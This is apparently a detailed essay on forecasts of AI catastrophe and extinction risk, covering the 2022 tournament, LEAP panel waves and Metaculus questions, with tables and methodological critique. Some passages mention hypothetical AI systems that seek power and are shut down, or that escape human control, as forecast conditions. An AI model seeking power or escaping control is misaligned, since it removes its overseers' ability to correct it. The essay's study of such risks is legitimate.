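The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because they are medians. The two groups' totals are much closer than their forecasts for existential catastrophe, for two reasons. Counting a broader set of outcomes reduced the ratio between their forecasts for the years before 2100 from 167 to less than five. Extending the period then reduced the ratio to 1.3 and the gap from 27 percentage points to 10.

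Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that machines would gain physical abilities slowly, and that society would hold back some powerful systems.

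These forecasts make it harder to call the sceptics complacent. Several of them said a risk of around 1% was alarming. But a thousand-year forecast is even harder to check than one for 2100, so the agreement is better evidence of the two groups' general outlook than of the size of the risk.

### Turning interviews into warning signs

In a related project, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for better cruxes by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters individually for an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, named plausible events along the way, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2070, and said how each event would change that estimate. The organisers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

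A writing team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The organisers chose a shorter list using those answers and rankings by colleagues standing in for concerned experts. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts answered a few each.

The organisers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much someone expects to learn from the answer. If *U* is AI extinction by 2100 and *C* is the event in question, then

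value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far an estimate has moved from *p* to *q*. It is zero when the estimate doesn't change. Dividing the result by its maximum, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) with *p* = P(U), gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the question would remove. An oracle who revealed whether AI would cause extinction would score 100%.

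Rosenberg and colleagues, who used the same measure, give the example of Alice, who puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 20% and the probability of another event at 35%. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if the event happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, these two changes score about 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or 0.0045. The maximum is 0.217, so learning whether the event happens would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, which is a good score by the standards of these studies.

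The table gives the average share of uncertainty removed, then the average factor by which the event would multiply a person's estimated probability of extinction.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel or the internet | 3.6%, ×13 | 1.3%, ×1.9 |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the global response is ineffective | 6.3%, ×23 | Not asked |
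| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.6%, ×2.4 | 3.0%, ×1.4 |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 0.5%, ×1.3 | 10.2%, ×4.2 |
| By 2070, no general AI system shows good signs of alignment | 0.4%, ×0.8 | 14.7%, ×1.5 |
| By 2030, AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 0.3%, ×1.1 | 0.2%, ×0.8 |

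The superforecasters responded most to AI doing visible harm, while the experts responded most to signs that alignment was failing. But each question had only four to eight answers, so one person could decide the ranking. The superforecasters' top question for 2030 got most of its score from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have multiplied their estimate of extinction by a hundred if it happened. None of the differences between questions was statistically significant.

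Among questions for 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times higher on average than popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because the same eight superforecasters had helped choose which interview questions reached the final survey.

Seven superforecasters estimated the risk of AI extinction in July 2023 and again in early 2024. One went from 0.1% to 0.4%, another went from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five did not change. McCaslin and colleagues say that recent events or the exercise itself could have caused the two increases. The group's figure rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, but an ordinary average of the individual estimates could have reached only about 0.8%. The rest of the increase presumably comes from the new method, which averaged the probability of each scenario separately from the risk within it.

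### How the 2022 forecasts scored

By mid-2025 the answers to some of the tournament's short-range questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of 172 questions, presumably counting different dates and parts of a question separately. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

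Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

Both groups expected slower progress in AI than occurred. Three of the main examples are benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts' median forecast for this was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

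| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI but hurt it on climate. This helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall despite the experts'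 clear lead on AI.

Superforecasters were also slow to anticipate AI progress in other tests. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best. Forecasters don't always make such errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in a later survey the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Respondents to the same survey underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points.

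### Should these errors raise estimates of catastrophe?

The people who gave higher probabilities of catastrophe also predicted AI progress more accurately, though everyone expected it to be slower than it was. If advanced AI is dangerous and is arriving sooner than forecasters thought, there is more time before 2100 for something to go wrong and less time to prepare. This argument implies that the 2022 estimates were too low, especially the superforecasters'.

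The ratios in the table's last column roughly measure the strength of this evidence. The four results aren't independent, because all of them reflect language models improving faster than expected. It therefore seems more reasonable to treat them as little more than one observation, favouring the experts by about 3 to 1, than to multiply the ratios as if they were independent, which would give about 65 to 1.

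A reader who trusted the experts and superforecasters equally would average their 2022 median estimates of AI extinction risk, 3% and 0.38%, to get 1.7%. Giving the experts three times as much weight as the superforecasters would raise that to 2.3%, and trusting only the experts would raise it to 3%. Since the experts also underestimated progress, a reader could reasonably go higher, but the scores don't indicate how much higher. The calculation also assumes that the group better at forecasting benchmarks is better at forecasting extinction by the same margin.

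The usual reply is that how capable AI becomes and how much harm it does are separate questions. To kill everyone, AI would have to be capable enough, act in ways that threaten human survival, overcome the practical difficulty of reaching everyone, and withstand attempts to stop it. A mathematics score is evidence mainly about the first condition. Knowing how to build AI systems also doesn't make someone an expert on weapons or on how governments respond to emergencies.

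The 2023 collaboration supports this reply. Its two sides gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100, but their probabilities of existential catastrophe differed by more than a factor of 100. The sceptics had also said in advance that if AI could create and deploy new AI software by itself by 2030, their median estimate of that risk would only double, to 0.21%. It would be inconsistent to expect a good Olympiad result to raise their estimate by much more.

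The reply doesn't apply to every low estimate, though. Some sceptics had argued that general AI was harder to build than experts thought, or that 2100 was too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. Anyone whose estimate depends on such claims should raise it after the results of 2025. Someone who expects very capable AI but thinks killing everyone is nearly impossible has much less reason to do so.

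The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their long-run forecasts. That counts against simply trusting whichever side scored better, but the test was weak. Even with all 169 participants, the margin of error on a correlation would be about 0.15 either way. The scores also combined AI with climate, weapons and other subjects, so the test could have missed a link between accuracy about AI and beliefs about AI risk.

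Accuracy on short-term questions may not be much of a guide to accuracy about 2100. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* expresses uncertainty about how far to defer to superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven, when there are no persuasive arguments to go with their forecasts. The same caution should apply to experts, whose record on such questions is no better.

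More questions will resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. The evaluation question from the 2023 collaboration will be more informative about danger, because it concerns what AI systems could do if they escaped human control. Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe will provide almost no evidence about which group was right, because both thought it very likely. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave it a 99.99% chance and the median AI expert 99.65%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.003.

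## A panel that questions the same experts repeatedly, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month. Murphy and colleagues plan to run it for at least three years and to repeat earlier questions from the second year, so that they can follow individuals as well as groups. In spring 2026 the panel answered a question about AI's overall impact for the second time. It made its first forecasts of AI catastrophe a few weeks later.

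### Who is on the panel

By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey.

| Field | Experts | Where the institute looked for them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 76 | Highly cited authors, and authors of top-rated papers at leading AI conferences |
| AI industry | 76 | Contributors to leading models, and staff of well-funded AI companies |
| Economics | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of US economists, and conferences on the economics of AI |
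| Policy | 119 | Research staff at institutions that work on AI policy |

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had already taken part in demanding studies for the institute, so they are probably more patient with forecasting questions than most people. The institute weights the public group's answers to match the US population.

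Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on LEAP's lists for the four fields (7%) agreed to join. The panel's other experts presumably came from panellists' recommendations and from TIME magazine's lists of influential people in AI. The 2023 survey of machine learning researchers had about twice that response rate, but it took only a quarter of an hour, whereas LEAP's panellists are asked to complete a survey every month. Of the 67 superforecasters invited, 60 took part.

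The experts who joined differed from those invited in two ways that could affect estimates of catastrophe. Twenty-eight percent had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. When Murphy and colleagues gave the over-represented groups less weight, their main results hardly changed. But they ran that check on the first three waves, which covered AI's progress, adoption and social effects. Ties to effective altruism probably affect estimates of catastrophe more than they affect answers on those topics.

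Each wave has five or six forecasting questions. Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, and both can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Both spent far more time per question than the researcher surveys allow, but far less total time than the dozens of hours that participants spent on the 2022 tournament.

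### What a panel can separate

Suppose 300 experts rate AI's importance and give an average score of 7.80 out of 10. A year later only 200 of them answer, and the average is 8.06. Researchers who couldn't link the two sets of answers would report a rise of 0.26. With a panel, they can look up what the same 200 people said the first time. If their earlier average was 7.86, they raised their scores by an average of 0.20. The other 0.06 is a composition effect, because the 100 people who left had given lower scores on average.

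Linking the answers also shows changes in opinion that cancel out in an average. If half a group becomes much more worried and the other half much less worried, the average may not move at all. Repeated cross-sectional surveys, which use a fresh sample each time, can't distinguish this from a group in which nobody changed their mind.

Dropout limits what a panel can show. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and then by only 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts completed the second survey. If at most 339 completed the first, the fall was at most 18%, so the two sources must count people slightly differently. Either way, comparing only people who answered twice can't show how the views of those who left would have changed. Experts who dropped out because they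 found the surveys tedious, or were too busy building AI systems, may have learned different things from the past year.

Being on the panel may also change people's forecasts. Someone who spends 44 minutes a month forecasting AI, and writes out their reasons each time, may learn more about it. The institute also lets participants compare their forecasts with other people's and, once questions resolve, see how accurate they were. This feedback is useful, but it could bring experts' and superforecasters' forecasts closer together even if nothing new happened in AI. Giving the repeated questions to some newly recruited experts would help measure the effect, since they wouldn't have taken part in earlier waves.

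LEAP is also limited by its late start. It collected its first answers in summer 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release and several months after the first reasoning models, so it can't show how either affected anyone's estimates. It can only track changes since then, including any that came with the agents of 2026.

### Expected impact rose, and the gap narrowed

The first question the institute repeated uses the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ten-level ranking of technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9, a technology of the millennium. Only something as important as the rise of humans reaches level 10.

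Participants gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040. A participant's expected level is the average of these levels, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who gave 50% to level 7, 30% to level 8 and 20% to level 9 would have an expected level of 7.7.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both Wave 1, in summer 2025, and Wave 8, in April and May 2026. It also reported how the public's answers changed.

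| Average expected level for 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

Both groups raised their expectations, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts, so the gap between them shrank by slightly more than half. This time the superforecasters moved towards the experts' view, whereas during the 2022 tournament the gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their estimates.

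Most individuals moved little. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% (roughly 40 people) rose by more than one level and 11% (roughly 29) fell by more than one. The modest rise in the averages doesn't show these large moves in both directions. Some of the movement may be noise, since people don't give exactly the same answer twice to a question this broad.

The level that each person considered most likely changed more visibly. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 (38%) to "technology of the century" in 2026 (43%).

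The institute's summary doesn't give margins of error for these changes, but a rough estimate is possible. About a quarter of people moved by more than one level, which is consistent with individual changes having a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. At most 60 of the 264 people were superforecasters, so the standard error of their average change would be at least 0.12 levels, compared with about 0.06 for the experts. Each group's rise is then around three standard errors, so it is fairly clear that both groups came to expect more from AI. The difference between the two rises is only about one and a half standard errors, so it is much less clear that the groups came closer together.

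Dropout adds some doubt about the size of the rise. The 264 people are about two thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters who completed at least one early wave. If the missing experts had not changed their minds, the average rise for all experts would have been about 0.13 instead of 0.20.

Members of the public had also taken part in earlier waves, and their average forecast barely changed. This is weak evidence that being on the panel wasn't enough to raise people's forecasts, because the public spent less time on each survey and may have followed AI less closely between waves.

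The scale measures how much a technology changes the world, not how much harm it does. Electricity and agriculture rank high on it, and a forecaster could move AI from level 7 to level 9 after becoming more hopeful about medicine. A higher rating therefore doesn't show that a forecaster thinks catastrophe is more likely, though people who expect AI to become very powerful may well see more ways for it to go wrong. In the same wave, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public, the group that also expected AI to matter least.

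### Catastrophe forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe under slow and rapid progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

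| Median expert's probability of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. The larger ratio for 2030 makes sense, because an assistant of limited ability has little chance of killing 800 million people within a few years. But the slow scenario only describes progress up to 2030. AI could still become extremely capable in the following 70 years, so the 2% is not an estimate for a world that never develops advanced AI.

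Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk from 10% to 2%, because the gap between the two forecasts includes everything a forecaster expects to accompany rapid progress. People who imagine rapid progress may also imagine an arms race or weak regulation, which could be dangerous in themselves. The institute therefore says that its scenarios only partially identify the extra risk from speed.

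In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about how far a disaster would spread. Some expected smaller accidents to prompt governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

#### How much of all catastrophic risk comes from AI

The institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert put the chance of this at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute then divided each person's AI estimate by their estimate for all causes. The median share was about two thirds in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

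These figures suggest that experts think the risk from other dangers is similar in both scenarios. In the rapid scenario, subtracting 10% from 15% leaves about 5% for everything else. In the slow scenario, if 2% is 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%, which again leaves about 5%. These subtractions are approximate, because the medians may come from different people's answers, but nearly all of the extra risk in the rapid scenario seems to come from AI.

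The share depends on what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in almost every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without AI was hard to imagine. Others treated those routes as substantial risks even without AI. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of an engineered pandemic and still give AI different shares, if only one of them counts a pandemic as caused by AI when the attackers used it for part of the work.

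#### Superforecasters expected smaller disasters more often

Wave 9 also covered a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035. Multiplying these medians gives a rough chance of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for experts, and 18% and 35% for superforecasters.

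Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation less often. Few of these events would come near the death threshold for AI catastrophe, which is about 16 million times higher.

Experts seem to think it is unlikely but possible that a serious AI incident would lead to a catastrophe. Any AI catastrophe would also count as a smaller harm event. If the median expert's chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is between 1% and 5%, and the chance of a harm event by then is 62%, a catastrophe would also occur in about 2% to 8% of the cases where there is a harm event.

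Superforecasters gave the higher figure here, although their estimates of AI catastrophe in 2022 were much lower than the experts'. Which group gives the higher estimate can evidently depend on the threshold. A forecaster can consider catastrophe unlikely and still expect AI to cause lesser harms.

#### The missing superforecaster medians

The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives experts' median estimates of catastrophe but not superforecasters'. It also gives no overall probability of AI catastrophe weighted by how likely each scenario is, so it doesn't show whether the two groups disagree about catastrophe less than they did in 2022.

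Omissions of this sort have caused complaints before. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that a summary of Wave 5, published in February 2026, left out nuance contained in the full report. The question was when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. The company has an obvious interest in how people compare its forecasters with machines, but its general point is fair, because many readers will only see the summary.

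The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. This wave dealt with the benefits of AI and did not add a second set of catastrophe forecasts. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. Forecast life expectancy in the United States in 2100 was ten years higher in the rapid scenario. A month earlier, the same panel had judged a global catastrophe five times as likely in that scenario. These experts seem to expect rapid progress to increase both the benefits of AI and the risk of catastrophe, which is another reason not to treat expected impact as a measure of danger.

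### A prediction of votes reported as a probability

Calculating an overall probability of catastrophe requires the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress. Wave 1 appeared to provide these. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one.

The experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of progress, rather than how likely each scenario was. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the discrepancy, and the blogger titotal explained why the two can differ in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

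Imagine a forecaster who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because some people are easily impressed. The share of the panel that she should expect to choose "rapid" is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

Her answer to the survey would be 36%, well above the probability she gives to rapid progress. If she had answered 23% and had the same opinion of the panel, her probability of rapid progress would have been only about 4%.

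The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the forecaster should give the mean of her distribution, 36%. Under absolute error, she should give the median, which is 20% because she thinks rapid progress will probably not happen.

Hardly anyone is likely to have done this arithmetic during the survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly because it described the scenarios in detail, and titotal suspects that many people just gave their own probability of each scenario. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had. The published 23% therefore probably mixes answers to two different questions, in unknown proportions.

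The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the white paper made before the correction still have the old wording. Karger defended the question itself, saying that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a count of votes can be scored. He also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report and recommended asking for both the direct probability and a prediction that can be scored.

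That seems the better design. A scoreable question is useful, but most readers want to know what the experts themselves believe, which the vote question can't measure.

The error matters less for the panel's estimates of catastrophe than for its view of AI progress. Suppose someone accepts the Wave 9 medians for 2100 and puts the risk under moderate progress at 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Treating 23% and 28% as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress gives an overall risk of 5.3%. Cutting the probability of rapid progress to 4%, and raising that of moderate progress to match, lowers the overall risk to 4.4%. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 80% likely and moderate progress 20% likely would get 9%. The main advantage of conditional forecasts is that a reader who disagrees with the panel about the speed of progress can still use its estimates of danger.

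Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario is already optimistic about technology. In Wave 1 it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. An expert who thinks even that is unlikely would have to treat the slow scenario as the closest match, and may find it hard to say how dangerous such a world would be. Wave 9's slow scenario is similar in outline, so the 2% might have been lower if the panel had considered a world with less progress.

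### Why the panel doesn't show a fall since 2022

Wave 9 used the same definition of AI catastrophe as the 2022 tournament, so it is tempting to line up the results.

| Median probability of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 2022 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2026 experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
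| 2026 experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts gave 12% for 2100 in 2022 and 2% or 10% in 2026, depending on the scenario. The lower figures don't necessarily mean they became less worried, partly because each 2026 forecast assumes a particular pace of AI progress. The 2022 figure already included each forecaster's doubts about that pace, so the comparable 2026 figure would be an average across the scenarios.

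The conditions can't account for the whole difference, though. If each person's estimate for moderate progress lies between their other two, their overall estimate must as well. The panel's median overall estimate for 2100 would then be between 2% and 10%, below the 12% of 2022, whatever speed of progress the panel expects.

The remaining difference could easily come from who answered. The 12% is imprecise because it is the median of only 30 AI specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited them for a tournament about existential risk, whereas LEAP looks for people whom policymakers would consult about AI, including economists and company staff who may never have worked on catastrophe. Ties to effective altruism were also more common in 2022, when 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended a meetup. In LEAP, 28% had any such tie before weighting and 12% after it, by the institute's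 deliberately broad definition.

Suppose a quarter of the panel has the same views as the 2022 specialists, so half of that quarter gives 12% or more, while only one in five of the other panellists does. Then about 28% of the whole panel gives 12% or more, and the median is below 12%, even though nobody has changed their mind since 2022.

The earlier dates don't show a consistent fall either. For 2030, the 2022 figure of 0.35% lies between the two new ones, although the time left before 2030 had shrunk from about eight years to four and a half. Someone who thought the danger was spread evenly over those years would have roughly halved their estimate by 2026 without becoming less worried. For 2050, the 2022 figure equals the new one for rapid progress. The 2022 figure is higher than both new ones only for 2100.

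The same difficulty affects any claim about convergence. In 2022 the AI experts' median for 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters'. If superforecasters still gave 2.13% in 2026, and LEAP's experts gave between 2% and 10% overall, the ratio would be between about one and five. The gap could narrow this way just because the institute had recruited less worried experts, even if no expert or superforecaster had changed their estimate.

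There is more evidence on other questions. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed about AI's progress and adoption in the first three waves, though superforecasters expected slightly less of both. By spring 2026 the two groups were also closer on AI's overall impact, though chance or feedback from earlier waves may have contributed. Their forecasts of smaller disasters were fairly close too, and the superforecasters' figure was higher. The groups could still disagree greatly about catastrophe despite these similarities, as the 2023 collaboration showed.

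A second round of the Wave 9 question would be a much better test of convergence if the institute published superforecasters' medians, overall probabilities and how many people raised or lowered their estimates. Asking the 2022 participants again would be even more informative, because their first answers predate ChatGPT.

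## Metaculus and Manifold forecasts since 2020

The public forecasting site Metaculus has had questions about AI catastrophe open since 2018, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel began only in 2025. The surviving record of Metaculus forecasts has gaps, but it includes some from before ChatGPT and some from after the first reasoning models.

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts in two ways. The community prediction is roughly the median. The "Metaculus prediction" gives more weight to users with better records on resolved questions. Tamay explains in *A Global Catastrophe This Century* that this forecast also becomes more extreme when many of the strongest forecasters agree.

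Metaculus's community predictions and weighted forecasts can differ widely. In May 2021, the community prediction for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 24%, while the weighted forecasts for the separate causes added up to about 14%. Someone who works with Metaculus confirmed at the time that the weighted forecast for any cause was between those figures. Comparing a weighted forecast from one year with a community prediction from another therefore can't show a trend.

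### The weighted forecast doubled between 2022 and 2023

In October 2018 Tamay, a Metaculus user, began the Ragnarök series, a set of questions about what might kill a large part of humanity this century. The series uses the same 10% threshold for a catastrophe as the 2022 tournament. It defines near-extinction as a catastrophe that cuts the population by at least 95% within 25 years, leaving at most about 400 million of today's eight billion people.

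Tamay (2021) published the weighted forecasts in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* and later updated them twice. The table adds a near-extinction figure from *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, which dates from about the end of 2021.

| Weighted forecast, by 2100 | AI catastrophe | AI near-extinction | Nuclear, biological, climate and nanotechnology catastrophes, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
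| February 2021 | 3.99% | 1.88% | 10.6% |
| About the turn of 2021–22 | – | 2.6% | – |
| 19 June 2022 | 3.06% | 1.56% | 4.8% |
| 24 September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% | 4.4% |

Both AI forecasts roughly doubled between June 2022 and September 2023. ChatGPT's release was one of several possible causes in those 15 months, and two readings are too few to tell which of them contributed to the rise.

The rise was specific to AI. The combined forecast for the four other dangers barely changed, since nuclear war went up and biotechnology went down, so forecasters as a group had not simply become more pessimistic about the century. The implied chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, calculated by dividing the near-extinction figure by the catastrophe figure, rose only from 51% to 55%, so they also hadn't come to see such a catastrophe as much deadlier.

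June 2022 was a low starting point, though. The forecast for AI catastrophe was already 3.99% in February 2021, as Tamay first reported, so it rose by about half from then to September 2023 rather than doubling. The near-extinction forecast apparently fell by 40% in the first half of 2022 before it rose again.

Large swings had happened before. In August 2019 Metaculus (2019) opened a question on when the odds of AI catastrophe in the community prediction would either double or halve. The median forecast was November 2022, but the question resolved on 1 March 2020, after about six months. The resolution doesn't record whether the odds had doubled or halved, but a change that large in so short a time makes a doubling over 15 months look less remarkable.

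The weighted forecast of 3.06% dates from the month the 2022 tournament began. It was much closer to the superforecasters' median of 2.13% than to the AI experts' 12%.

The text of the post's September 2023 version still gives the total risk of near-extinction as about 1.9%, the sum of the June 2022 figures. The newer figures in its tables add up to 3.7%, so the tables are the better source to quote.

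### Community predictions up to 2026

The available weighted forecasts end in September 2023. Later readings are community predictions, which Metaculus shows on its question pages. The table lists them by question, with a dash where the number of forecasters is unknown. Dates near the start or end of a year are approximate.

| Question | Date | Forecasters | Community prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
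| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | May 2021 | – | 24% |
| | March 2024 | – | 36% |
| | October 2024 | 347 | 30% |
| | August 2025 | 398 | 35% |
| | October 2025 | 413 | 33% |
| If a catastrophe occurs, AI is the cause | September 2024 | 368 | 35% |
| | Turn of 2024–25 | 384 | 30% |
| | October 2025 | 433 | 27% |
| | June 2026 | 468 | 25% |
| If an AI catastrophe occurs, it cuts the population by 95% or more | September 2024 | – | 65% |
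| | Turn of 2024–25 | 241 | 45% |
| | August 2025 | – | 22% |
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | July 2019 | – | 1% |
| | March 2024 | – | 2% |
| | January 2025 | – | 1% |
| | October 2025 | About 1,800 | 1% |
| Humans extinct five years after AGI | October 2024 | 70 | 1% |
| | October 2025 | 142 | 2% |
| AI cuts the population below 5,000 by 2100 | Turn of 2024–25 | 44 | 1% |
| | October 2025 | 76 | 2% |

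The question with the most forecasters is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). Its community prediction was 1% in October 2025. NunoSempere's *Daily commit* (2021), an update to a database of forecasts, recorded the same median for July 2019, with a mean of 8%. No readings are available between July 2019 and March 2024, so the prediction could have changed in response to ChatGPT and then returned to its earlier level.

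The snapshots from 2024 and 2025 differ little in percentage points. Small changes are hard to see because a displayed 1% could be anything from about 0.5% to 1.5%. Another reading, from 2024 or later, was 0.3%.

Two newer questions went from 1% to 2%. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, by will_aldred (2024), doubled its number of forecasters over the same year. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, by lbiii (2024), went from 44 forecasters to 76. With so few forecasters and such heavily rounded figures, these increases are weak evidence that anyone became more worried. The AGI question also stood at 7% around the start of 2025, a larger change than the comparison of two readings a year apart shows.

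The mean forecasts on these questions are much higher than the medians. Metaculus showed a mean of 13.2% for extinction five years after AGI in October 2024, and a mean of 19.1% for a population below 5,000 around the turn of 2024–25. The median was 1% in both cases. On the second question, if half the forecasters answered 1% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 37%. It would be fairer to say that half of that group think the outcome almost certainly won't happen and many of the rest are very worried.

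### How the Ragnarök questions combine

The Ragnarök series has no single question on the chance that AI will nearly wipe out humanity. Three questions have to be multiplied:

P(AI near-extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, if there is a catastrophe) × P(at least 95% die, if AI is the cause)

Around the start of 2025, the community predictions were 33%, 30% and 45%. Multiplying the first two gives a 9.9% chance of AI catastrophe, and multiplying that by the third gives a 4.5% chance of AI near-extinction.

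Doing the same with earlier and later readings shows a clear fall.

| Readings from | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI near-extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| September and October 2024 | 30% × 35% = 10.5% | 10.5% × 65% = 6.8% |
| Turn of 2024–25 | 33% × 30% = 9.9% | 9.9% × 45% = 4.5% |
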